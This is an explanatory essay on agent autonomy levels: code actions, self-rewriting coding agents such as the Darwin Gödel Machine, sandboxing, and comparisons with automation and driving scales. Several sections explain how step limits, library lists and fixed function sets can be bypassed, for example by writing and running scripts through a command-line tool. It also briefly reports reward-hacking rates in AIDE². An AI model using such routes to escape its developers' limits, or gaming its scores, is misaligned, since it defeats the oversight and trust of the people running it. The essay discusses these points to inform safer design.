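Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define a multi-agent system more broadly in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Their definition covers any system in which several agents can affect what the others do or know, so two agents that edit the same calendar qualify even if neither calls the other. They concluded from conversations with companies that deliberately connected agents were still rare in mid-2026. The main exception was coding, where agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

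The number of agents in a system doesn't determine its level, so Mitchell and colleagues list the two separately. A hundred routers that never interact are all at level 2, while a single agent in a loop is at level 4. A description of a multi-agent system should give the number of agents, their levels, and the connections between them, because connections can put the whole system at a higher level than any of its parts. For example, if a sales router and a support router can pass a message back and forth, each makes one choice among fixed branches, but together they form a loop whose length depends on the models' outputs.

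Connecting agents also weakens limits that apply to one agent at a time. If the main agent can take 20 steps and start a worker at each of them, and every worker has its own 20 steps, the workers can take 400 steps. If the workers can start workers too, the next layer can take 8,000. A developer who wants to cap the cost of answering one customer therefore needs a budget that all the agents share. For permissions, Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent created by another should generally receive only a subset of its creator's permissions.

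## What changes when the model writes the code it runs?

At level 5, the model acts by writing code that the system runs, and an action written this way is called a code action. Developers using Hugging Face's smolagents library can choose an agent that writes its actions in JSON or in Python, which is the default. Hugging Face's *smolagents* distinguishes agents that write their actions in code from agents that people use to write software. On the surfing site, the agent would write code only to answer customers. A coding assistant usually does both, because it writes software for its user and runs commands to test it.

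### One request written two ways

Suppose the customer who forgot their passport writes again. They can now come on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and they want to know which morning and which beach would be best. The company uses ten beaches, and a lesson needs a free instructor. An agent that writes structured function calls might begin like this:

```
{"name": "get_free_staff", "arguments": {"date": "2026-12-08"}}
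{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"beach": "North Beach", "date": "2026-12-08"}}
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"beach": "South Beach", "date": "2026-12-08"}}
```

If instructors are free on all three days, the full comparison takes 3 staff calls and 30 weather calls. The model may be able to request several calls at once, but all 33 results still go into the memory, and the model has to compare the forecasts by reading them. An agent that writes code actions could do the same work with one short program:

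```
def score(forecast):
    return forecast["wave_height"] - 0.05 * forecast["wind_speed"]

options = []
for date in ["2026-12-08", "2026-12-09", "2026-12-10"]:
    if get_free_staff(date):
        for beach in BEACHES:
            options.append((score(get_weather(beach, date)), beach, date))

print(sorted(options, reverse=True)[:3])
```

`BEACHES` is a list the developer has provided. The `for` lines are loops that repeat the lookup for every date and beach. The `if` line skips all ten forecasts for a day when no instructor is free, without another request to the model. `score(get_weather(beach, date))` nests one function inside another, so each forecast goes straight into the calculation. The program stores the results in `options`, and only the best three go back into the agent's memory.

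The model, not the company, wrote the `score` function and its rule for weighing waves against wind. Waves of 1.5 metres with a 10 km/h wind score 1.0, while waves of 2 metres with a 30 km/h wind score 0.5. The rule may suit an experienced surfer, but in calm weather it always prefers the biggest waves, which could be dangerous for a beginner. The program would run without an error whether or not the rule suited the user.

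Code also changes what a step limit does. The program makes up to 33 calls, but smolagents would count it as a single step. If the loop sent messages instead of fetching forecasts, the agent could message every customer in one step. A developer who wants to limit the number of messages therefore has to count them inside the messaging function.

Still, a program like this doesn't necessarily give the agent new powers over the outside world. If the system limits the model's code to the supplied functions, arithmetic and basic operations on text and lists, the program can affect the outside world only through calls that a level 4 agent could have made one at a time. The model could write a new way to rank beaches, for example, but it couldn't issue refunds unless a supplied function allowed it.

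### Does code work better than structured calls?

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models with actions written as Python code, JSON or a fixed text format. They wrote 82 tasks in areas such as travel planning and finance, most of which needed several calls to several tools. A model had at most ten turns to reach the exact answer, and after each turn it received the result of its action or an error message.

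The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 61 of the 82 tasks (74.4%) with code, 44 (53.7%) with text and 43 (52.4%) with JSON. It also needed fewer turns with code, averaging 5.5 compared with more than 7.5 for either text or JSON. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, but Claude Instant, for example, solved 31.7% of the tasks with JSON and only 20.7% with code. None of the freely downloadable models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

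The researchers also tested single function calls, where loops and nesting can't help. Most models did about as well with code as with the other formats, or better, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the large amount of code in the models' training data. The much bigger gap on the 82 tasks probably comes mainly from code's ability to combine calls. But the researchers chose those tasks because they need several tools, so the gap of about 20 points is a poor estimate of how much code would help an agent that usually makes one lookup and replies.

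More recent tests have looked at how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) an agent uses, as well as whether it succeeds. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* discusses agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Such an agent may have hundreds of tools, and the model usually receives descriptions of all of them before it starts work. In Anthropic's example, an agent that reads only the descriptions it needs and processes data in code uses 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000.

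That is a saving of 98.7%, but it comes from a favourable example. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports an average saving of 37% from calling tools in code on complex research tasks. Accuracy rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on one internal test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports 53% less token overhead on identical tasks with 38 tools, and larger savings with more tools.

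Writing code is not worth the extra machinery for a single quick lookup. Anthropic also advises against it when the model should reason about all the intermediate results. On the surfing site, for example, a forecast might include a note that South Beach is closed. A model that read the forecast would probably notice, but the program above reads only the waves and wind, so it could recommend a closed beach.

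By late 2026, agents that do technical jobs commonly run their own code. Coding agents search a project, edit its files, run its tests and submit the finished change. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that in November 2025 solved 77.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that carry out whole research projects, from generating ideas to running experiments and writing papers.

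### Code that becomes a lasting tool

The `score` function disappears when the surfing program ends. An agent could instead save it under a name like `rank_beaches`, and the next customer's agent would find it alongside the functions the developer wrote.

An early system of this kind, *Voyager* (2023), played the video game Minecraft. It stored each skill as a program and retrieved relevant skills when it faced a new task. The model was instructed to write generic functions because later, more complex programs would reuse them. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) contrasts such libraries with tools that an agent makes for one task and then discards.

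Agents can decide which tools to keep in several ways. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which one agent writes a Python function with test cases, and another agent may use the function only after it passes. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) instead trains a model to write better tools, so that it can produce a function and its description in a single attempt. The paper also describes a library that drops rarely used tools after every 500 examples. With that library, the order of the problems affects the results, because later problems benefit from tools made for earlier ones. Two copies of the same agent could end up with different sets of tools if they served different customers.

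Commercial agents can do this too. Anthropic suggests that an agent save working code as a function and add a file of instructions, making it a "skill" that models can find and reuse. Several products support this format, but *EvoSkill* (2026) notes that people still write most skills by hand. EvoSkill aims to automate this by analysing an agent's failures and writing skills to address them.

Saving a function also saves any mistakes in it. If `rank_beaches` ranks beaches with big waves higher, every beginner who asks later may get the same bad advice. But a saved function is easier to review than a program that exists for only a few seconds. Someone at the company could read `rank_beaches` once, correct it and approve it like any other software.

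### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

An agent is itself a program, so a model that can edit software can also edit the agent it runs in. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests on programming tasks. Their system works as follows:

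1. The archive starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
2. The system picks a parent agent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and a large number of existing children lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
3. The parent receives the logs of its own attempts at the tasks. The model proposes one new feature, and the parent then adds it to its own code, which produces a new agent.
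4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the most promising agents also get a longer test of 200 tasks.
5. The system discards the new agent if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code. Otherwise the agent joins the archive, even if it is worse than its parent, and the process returns to step 2.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to Xia and colleagues, cost around $22,000.

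The improvements were fairly ordinary engineering. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, whereas later ones could view selected lines and replace specific passages. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose the best.

Keeping weaker agents helped. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their own parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, the system improved less. It also improved less when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the later agents were better at modifying code.

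Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the improvement somewhat, but most of it seems to be real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used to select it, while the original agent scored 14.2%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the original solved 19.0%.

However, the system could rewrite only part of itself. The underlying model never changed, nor did the rules for choosing parents and deciding which agents to keep. The researchers also chose the tests, so they determined what counted as an improvement.

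### The successors of 2026

Later systems changed how the search works, which tasks it covers or how much of the program it can edit. The table gives their scores before and after self-modification. The systems used different models and sets of tasks, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | SWE-bench Verified, selected tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
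| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| DGM-Hyperagents (2026) | Polyglot, all tasks | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| DGM-Hyperagents (2026) | Predicting which research papers a conference accepts | 0% | 71.0% |
| AIDE² (2026) | Mixed AI research tasks, average score | 0.703 | 0.778 |

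*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more evidence for each change. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases a change on one failed attempt at one task. The newer system can also compare one agent's attempts at different tasks, which helps distinguish a general weakness from a one-off failure. It can also compare two agents' attempts at the same task, so that the weaker agent can adopt what worked for the stronger one.

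With the same number of tests, an earlier successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 73.3% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, only three tasks fewer than the Mendel Gödel Machine. The difference on Polyglot was much larger (77.9% against 93.2%). When Liu and colleagues put a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, into the agent program that had developed on Polyglot, the agent solved 96.9% of the full set.

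In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure determines how the agent looks for improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the agent rewrite that procedure too. This should matter most outside programming, where being good at the task doesn't make an agent good at changing code. For paper acceptance, the hyperagent scored 71%, and a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task by hand scored 59%, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison is better than the one with the hyperagent's starting score of 0%, which is misleading because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format.

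Srikanth and colleagues' AIDE² offers the most direct comparison with human engineering. The system ran for eight days without human intervention, rewriting the code of an agent that does AI research. It accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. Every version had the same budget, and the researchers graded each one on held-out data. The final version scored 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers at the company behind AIDE² had developed over two years.

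The rewrites also reduced reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without doing the intended job better. On a separate set of tasks, the rate fell from 55% to 32%, though the researchers had not selected for a lower rate. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

But in this run, the human-built agent proposed all the rewrites. When a rewritten agent took over that job, it also found improvements, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was better at finding them than the human-built agent. AIDE² therefore shows that agents can improve an agent's program, but not that each improved agent is better at making the next one.

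The evidence for that stronger claim is more limited. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and had them produce agents for grading mathematics. These hyperagents made substantial progress in 50 rounds, while the original hyperagent typically made none. The researchers write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### What library lists and sandboxes limit

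A developer can restrict code that nobody has seen in advance, but different restrictions stop different things. By default, smolagents runs the model's code on the developer's own computer, in an interpreter that Hugging Face wrote for this purpose. The interpreter processes the code one operation at a time and blocks anything its rules don't allow. The code can load only libraries (collections of ready-made functions) that the developer has allowed, and the interpreter limits how long the code can run and how many operations it can perform.

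A library list limits which ready-made functions the code can load, but not how the code uses them. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* gives the example of Pillow, a harmless image library. If the developer allows it, the model's code could fill the hard drive by saving thousands of images. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI agents* recommends against extending the list at all. It suggests using the model's code only for things like logic, arithmetic and calling tools, and writing a separate, restricted tool for anything that involves a database or the internet. The surfing program would work under that rule.

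A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what running code can reach. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* warns that the default interpreter is not a security sandbox and recommends remote execution for untrusted code. Remote execution runs the code in a separate container or virtual machine, where filling the disk would do much less damage. An optional setting lets the sandbox return complex Python objects in a format that can run code when the developer's computer opens it, so smolagents leaves it off by default.

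Network access greatly affects what a sandbox can prevent. Liu and colleagues ran the Mendel Gödel Machine in containers with no network access and let it read the host's files but not change them. A container with an open connection would also protect the host's files from changes, but code inside it could send customers' addresses to a stranger.

A sandbox also doesn't limit the tools that the developer connects to it. In Anthropic's system, the model's program pauses when it needs a tool, the developer's code runs the tool outside the sandbox, and the program then continues with the result. If the surfing company connected its refund function this way, a faulty loop inside a secure sandbox could still refund every customer. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict the refund function itself.

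### Two definitions of full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues give two definitions of a fully autonomous agent, which I will call broad and narrow. The broad definition, in their table, is an agent whose model "creates & executes new code". The narrow definition, in their introduction, is a system that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

Under the broad definition, an agent that writes and runs the ten-line surfing program is at level 5, and so is any coding assistant that writes and runs a test. This definition is easy to apply because we only need to check whether the system runs code the model wrote. It also resembles the current smolagents scale, which puts code agents at the top. But it can rank agents oddly. For example, it puts a surfing agent whose code can only fetch and sort forecasts above an agent that can refund every booking through ordinary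 function calls, which is at level 4.

The narrow definition fits the researchers' argument better. They object to "complete freedom" in creating and running code because it could let a system override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a constraint. Every program runs on a computer with limited memory, so if any limit counts, no agent can reach level 5.

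A workable version would count a limit as a constraint only if it restricts effects that people care about, such as access to files, money or outside services, and holds no matter what code the model writes. The developer then has to find out whether it holds. A library list that the model's code can get around would not count, even if the developer intended it as a constraint.

The paper's discussion of security distinguishes the levels in another way, by whether developers control the code an agent can access. Developers who have this control can, for instance, block communication with third parties, whereas an agent that writes new code could create breaches they didn't foresee. This is a good reason to worry about such agents, but it doesn't separate the levels cleanly. A sandbox without a network connection also blocks communication with third parties, even when the agent writes its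 own code, unless a connected tool provides outside access.

### How a command line opens a fixed function set

The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is even less clear if one of an agent's functions runs commands. Suppose the surfing company adds a function called `run_command` so that its agent can search old booking files. The agent now has six functions, all written by the developer, and it still works in the ordinary loop. By its structure, it is at level 4. But the model could return these two calls:

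```
{"name": "run_command",
 "arguments": {"command": "echo 'print(1.5 - 0.05 * 10)' > score.py"}}
{"name": "run_command",
 "arguments": {"command": "python3 score.py"}}
```

The first call saves a one-line program in a file, and the second runs it. Both would pass the format check used at level 3, because the function's name is on the list and its input is text. This program does a harmless calculation, but the model could instead write a long one, save it for later or use it to start another agent. If Python is installed and nothing else restricts the commands, a level 4 agent with a command line has a fixed list of functions but can still do whatever a level 5 agent could do on the same computer.

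To build Live-SWE-agent, Xia and colleagues started with a simple agent, about 100 lines long, that could only run commands. They left its loop alone and changed the text that the model receives, adding instructions for creating tools as scripts and a reminder after each step to consider whether a new tool would help.

With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent then solved 75.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.6% for the original. With GPT-5, the figures were 68.4% and 65.0%. One tool it wrote was an editor that warns if the text to be replaced isn't in the file, which the standard command doesn't do. Another displayed library catalogue files in readable form. The original agent had the same command line and could have written these tools too, so the new instructions probably just made it do so more often.

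Some designs deliberately let the model add to its set of functions. *SEARL* (2026) gives the model a predefined tool that creates a new tool and runs it immediately. The inputs include the new tool's name, description and code. A developer who counted only the predefined functions would miss this. Command lines are also popular with users of coding agents. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, finds command-line programs and code libraries more effective for coding agents than tools connected through MCP.

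A free-text input doesn't always open the function set. An email function may send any text the model writes, but it doesn't run that text as a program. But two functions that are harmless separately can open the set together. For example, a function that saves files would open the set if the company also had a nightly job that ran every script in the same folder. To find out whether a function set is fixed, the developer has to check whether any text from the model can end up running as code, including later or in another program.

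### Three cases

The two definitions disagree about some common kinds of agent:

| System | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Code agent in a sandbox, with a list of allowed libraries and no network access | Level 5 | Below level 5, if the limits hold |
| Coding assistant that asks its user before each command | Level 5 | Probably below level 5 |
| Coding assistant that runs commands unasked, with network access | Level 5 | Level 5, unless other limits restrict it |

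The sandboxed agent creates and runs new code, which is all the broad definition requires. Under the narrow definition, it fits most naturally at level 4 if it also works in a loop. However, if one of its connected tools can send any message to any address, the lack of a network connection does little to constrain it.

The assistant that asks before running a command is the hardest to classify. The model writes each command and the program runs it, so under the broad definition it is at level 5 whether or not a person approves. But the paper's table gives the system all the control at that level, which is wrong if the user can refuse. Under the narrow definition, the rule that nothing runs without approval is predefined, although the user's individual decisions are not. This rule is a real constraint only if the user understands the commands, so a user who approves everything may in effect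 have the assistant in the last row.

That assistant still has some limits, such as the user's account permissions, but nobody has decided in advance what its code may do or which outside services it may contact. If it instead ran under an account that could read one folder and contact one website, the narrow definition could put it below level 5, even though its loop and model would be the same.

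The Darwin Gödel Machine is at level 5 under the broad definition, but probably not under the narrow one. Its agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access. They could modify only their own code, and a fixed set of tests evaluated the result. Under the narrow definition, a system that rewrites its own code can therefore be less autonomous than an ordinary coding assistant left running with internet access.

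## Do other autonomy scales grade the same thing?

Mitchell and colleagues write that higher levels on their scale correspond to less input from the user and less code written by the developers. These don't always go together. When a coding assistant asks before running each command, the model writes the code, but the user can still refuse to run it. Most other scales don't measure who writes the code. They grade how people and machines share the work, who has to be ready to take over, or what role the user plays, so two scales can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

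### Sharing one decision with a computer

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody at the time could build a robot that did one-off underwater jobs on its own, so the practical question was how much a computer should help the operator. They described ten levels of automation. The table applies a later, shorter wording of these levels to one decision on the surfing site, finding a new lesson time for the customer who forgot their passport.

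| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; staff find a time and book it |
| 2 | Lists every possible time |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one time |
| 5 | Books that time if staff approve |
| 6 | Books it unless staff object within a set period |
| 7 | Books it, then tells staff |
| 8 | Books it and tells staff only if they ask |
| 9 | Books it and decides whether to tell staff |
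| 10 | Decides everything and ignores staff |

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options staff see, levels 5 and 6 in whether staff must approve an action or only have time to veto it, and levels 7 to 9 in what staff learn afterwards. The scale also applies to programs without an AI model. A nightly script that cancels unpaid bookings and reports only when somebody asks is at level 8, but the five-level code scale doesn't cover it because the script uses no model output.

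The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a shorter scale of this sort, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. At its four levels, the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without any human involvement.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, the surfing site could collect every forecast and rank the possible times automatically, show the best three to a staff member, and book whichever one they pick. A single number for the whole system would not show that a person still makes the choice while the other three functions are almost fully automatic. The model was meant to help designers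 decide which functions to automate and how far, since automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of their work.

### Who has to be ready to take over?

The best-known levels of automation are probably those for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by the roles of the driver and the driving system. Up to level 2, the features support a person who is still driving, even if the car steers and brakes. From level 3, the feature drives. According to a chart from SAE International (2021), the person in the driver's seat at level 3 must drive when the feature requests it. At levels 4 and 5, the feature never needs them to take over, so these two levels differ in the conditions under which the car can drive itself, which are limited at level 4 and include all conditions at level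 5.

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* also distinguishes between trips where safety depends on a person driving if prompted and trips where the person must drive if prompted only to reach their destination. The same distinction would be useful for agents. If the surfing agent gets stuck after cancelling a lesson but before booking the new one, somebody has to step in quickly, whereas the customer just waits longer if it gets stuck before changing anything.

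SAE assigns a level to the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on one road and level 3 on another. It also defines a person's role by the system's design, not by what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Similarly, a user who approves every command without reading it still has the role of approver but isn't reviewing anything.

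Mirsky's (2025) six-level scale for AI agents treats handing over control as a skill. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a level 2 agent can do well-defined subtasks alone, while a level 3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person. The agents examined in *Agents of Chaos* could send email, run shell commands and manage files, but the researchers placed them at level 2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. On the code scale, an agent that writes and runs its own commands is at level 5 under the broad definition. Mirsky's scale therefore gives a low rank to agents that many people would find alarming because they have a lot of freedom and poor judgement about when to stop.

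### Several properties at once

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades four properties separately: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity, and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). Each system therefore gets a profile instead of a rank. The paper profiles four systems, including AlphaGo (a program that plays the board game Go) and a Waymo self-driving car.

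Autonomy levels A.1 to A.5 are adapted from SAE's levels of driving automation. At A.1, the system does one task automatically and a person directly oversees the rest. At A.2, it does a range of tasks while the person stays ready to take control. At A.3, it does most tasks but needs input for critical decisions. At A.4, it does all tasks under certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does all tasks without oversight.

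This works less well for agents than for cars, because driving is one task with known parts, while agents have no standard list of tasks. Suppose a travel company has an agent that converts prices into other currencies unsupervised. If "all tasks" means everything the company does, the agent performs only one of them, which suggests A.1. If it means everything in the agent's own job, the agent is at A.5.

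Efficacy combines how much an agent can change with where it acts:

| Environment | No impact (only observes) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, such as by giving them advice. In a physical one, it handles objects directly. It isn't clear where to put a surfing agent that refunds credit cards, because it moves real money without going through a person but touches no objects. This is a substantial gap, since many current agents act directly on bank accounts, inboxes and databases. Grade E.3 also covers both complete control of a simulation and slight control of physical objects, which hardly seem equally risky. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe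 the matrix as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate all five with the same request, from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent has the same model, tools and environment at every level. It can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate ordinary programs on a computer it shares with the user.

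At level 1, the user is an **operator** who runs the project. They decide to search for reports first and look at data later. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code. It can propose an action, but it does nothing until the user agrees.

At level 2, the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly. The user assigns the reading to the agent and handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over the agent's work at any time, for example if it keeps repeating the same search or cites papers that don't exist.

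At level 3, the user is a **consultant**, and the agent takes the lead. For example, if the user wants to see the research questions before the agent works on the data, they say so and the agent rewrites its plan. The agent asks which literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but might not be able to edit its work or take control.

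At level 4, the user is an **approver**. The agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It contacts the user only when it can't continue, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires approval, and the user can specify some of these actions in advance. Before writing the report, it proposes an informal document in bullet points and waits for a yes or no. At level 3, it might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

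At level 5, the user is an **observer**. The agent searches, analyses the data, works around obstacles and delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise influence the work.

| Level and user's role | Controls the agent must have | Examples (as of June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | User manages the plan, and invokes or approves actions | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
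| 2, collaborator | Either side can hand over control; both see progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3, consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4, approver | Approval for consequential actions; adjustable conditions | Devin, Manus |
| 5, observer | Emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

These names are easy to confuse with an earlier set. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind named five levels after the AI's role. In Lassiter and Bent's summary, the AI is a tool for minor subtasks at level 1, a consultant that helps when invoked at level 2, an equal collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads the work at level 4, and a fully autonomous "agent" at level 5. A "consultant" is therefore an AI at level 2 on this scale and a person at level 3 on the other. Morris and colleagues also use "agent" only for level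 5, although most systems called agents are below it.

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. If one agent gives a research request to another and the two constantly discuss it, the second agent could be at level 2 even though no person is involved. This definition is useful for describing how agents work together, but anyone who wants to know how much a person still decides has to check that the user is a person.

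### Why autonomy can be a design choice

If the same agent can work at all five levels, as in the research example, its capability doesn't determine its autonomy. Morris and colleagues connect the two more closely, since they expect higher levels of autonomy to become possible as AI becomes more capable.

Feng and colleagues also give a practical reason to keep them apart. Some companies' safety policies treat an agent as riskier if it can complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning its own revenue. Suppose one agent does this alone and another fails until its user gives a simple approval. A pass-or-fail test would count only the first as dangerous, although the risks are similar. This is a good argument against tests that never let a user help. It also shows that the step from approver to observer can be very small if approval takes one click.

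However, developers can't choose every level equally freely. Ordinary code can make an agent wait for approval before a refund, whatever model it uses. But code can't make the agent good at consulting its user, as level 3 requires, because the agent has to recognise what the user knows and when to ask. The models that Wan and colleagues tested hardly ever asked for help, even when they were failing. A developer who chose level 3 for such an agent would probably get something closer to level 5. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability influences autonomy, and they list the timing of consultation among their open questions. They also propose a test for an agent's level and certificates that would cap that level.

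### Two agents that change places

Feng and colleagues mention an agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision but has only a calculator as a tool. On the surfing site, such an agent could work out the total price of every booking. The model fills in the numbers, the developer's code runs the calculator once, and the program stores the result. Staff can read the log or switch the agent off. A coding agent, by contrast, might write and run programs while its user plans the work and approves each command.

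| Agent | Code scale | User-role scale |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended calculator agent | 3 (tool call) | 5 (observer) |
| Coding agent with approval for every command | 5 (broad definition) | 1 (operator) |

Neither ranking is wrong. The calculator agent can do almost nothing except arithmetic, which nobody checks, while the coding agent could do almost anything on the computer, but only with its user's consent. The coding agent's user is not quite a level 4 approver, because at that level the agent makes the plan and asks only about obstacles and consequential actions. If the coding agent planned its own work but still asked before every command, it would fit neither level neatly.

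In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a software library for agents. They scored what each application could do separately from how people oversaw it. GPT-Academic always consults its user, though it can run arbitrary code with access to the internet and the local computer. AutoTx never does, but it has only preconfigured tools and runs in a protected environment.

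An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, but the developer can also give it an automatic reply that lets it continue after a delay. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that could move the agent from level 5, where a human must approve an action, to level 6, where a human has a limited time to object.

### Objections to putting autonomy on one line

Critics of autonomy levels made a general version of this point before language-model agents existed. In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed studies of autonomy levels and concluded that they did little to help designers. It thought the levels focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. It also noted that one system can be at several levels at once, because people may control some functions while the computer handles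 others.

A year later, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw and colleagues rejected the idea that autonomy has a single dimension. They distinguished self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control). The coding agent above may have plenty of self-sufficiency but little self-directedness. They also argued that a machine's autonomy depends on the task and the situation, so assigning a level to the machine as a whole makes little sense.

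If we combine the two scales in the table into one score, the agents' ranking depends on how we weight the scales. Suppose we average the levels, giving weight *w* to the code scale and 1 − *w* to the user-role scale. The calculator agent scores 3*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − 2*w*, and the coding agent scores 5*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 4*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 2/3. With a smaller *w*, the calculator agent ranks as more autonomous, and with a larger *w*, the coding agent does. We can't determine the right weight from the agents themselves. By averaging, we also assume that the steps between levels are equal.

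The objection about tasks applies to most useful agents. The surfing agent might look up forecasts without being asked, need approval to issue refunds, and have no access to insurance claims. Grading it by its freest function would suggest that nobody supervises the refunds, while grading it by its most restricted function would suggest that somebody checks every forecast.

The second objection is fairly simple to answer by assigning the level to the feature in use, as SAE already does. The company could say its agent has an observer for forecasts and an approver for refunds. The first objection is harder to answer, because even a single function can get different grades for who wrote its code, who approves its use and how much it can change. Answering it requires either reporting several grades or deciding which one matters for the purpose.

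### What a coarse scale is good for

Even so, having some levels is better than having none. Automation researchers traditionally gave each task either to the human or to the machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Intermediate levels let them consider designs that keep the operator involved and test how those designs affect performance and situation awareness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly argue that without gradations, regulators could apply the same rules to very different agents, which would be needlessly strict for some or dangerously lax for others.

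Shared levels also let regulators write short rules, because each level means the same thing for every manufacturer. China released a mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving in August 2026, as reported in China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It covers cars at levels 3 and 4 and takes effect in July 2027, according to Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*. For example, level 3 cars must be able to hand control to the driver immediately. Manufacturers must also explain the level of automation, its limits and the driver's role.

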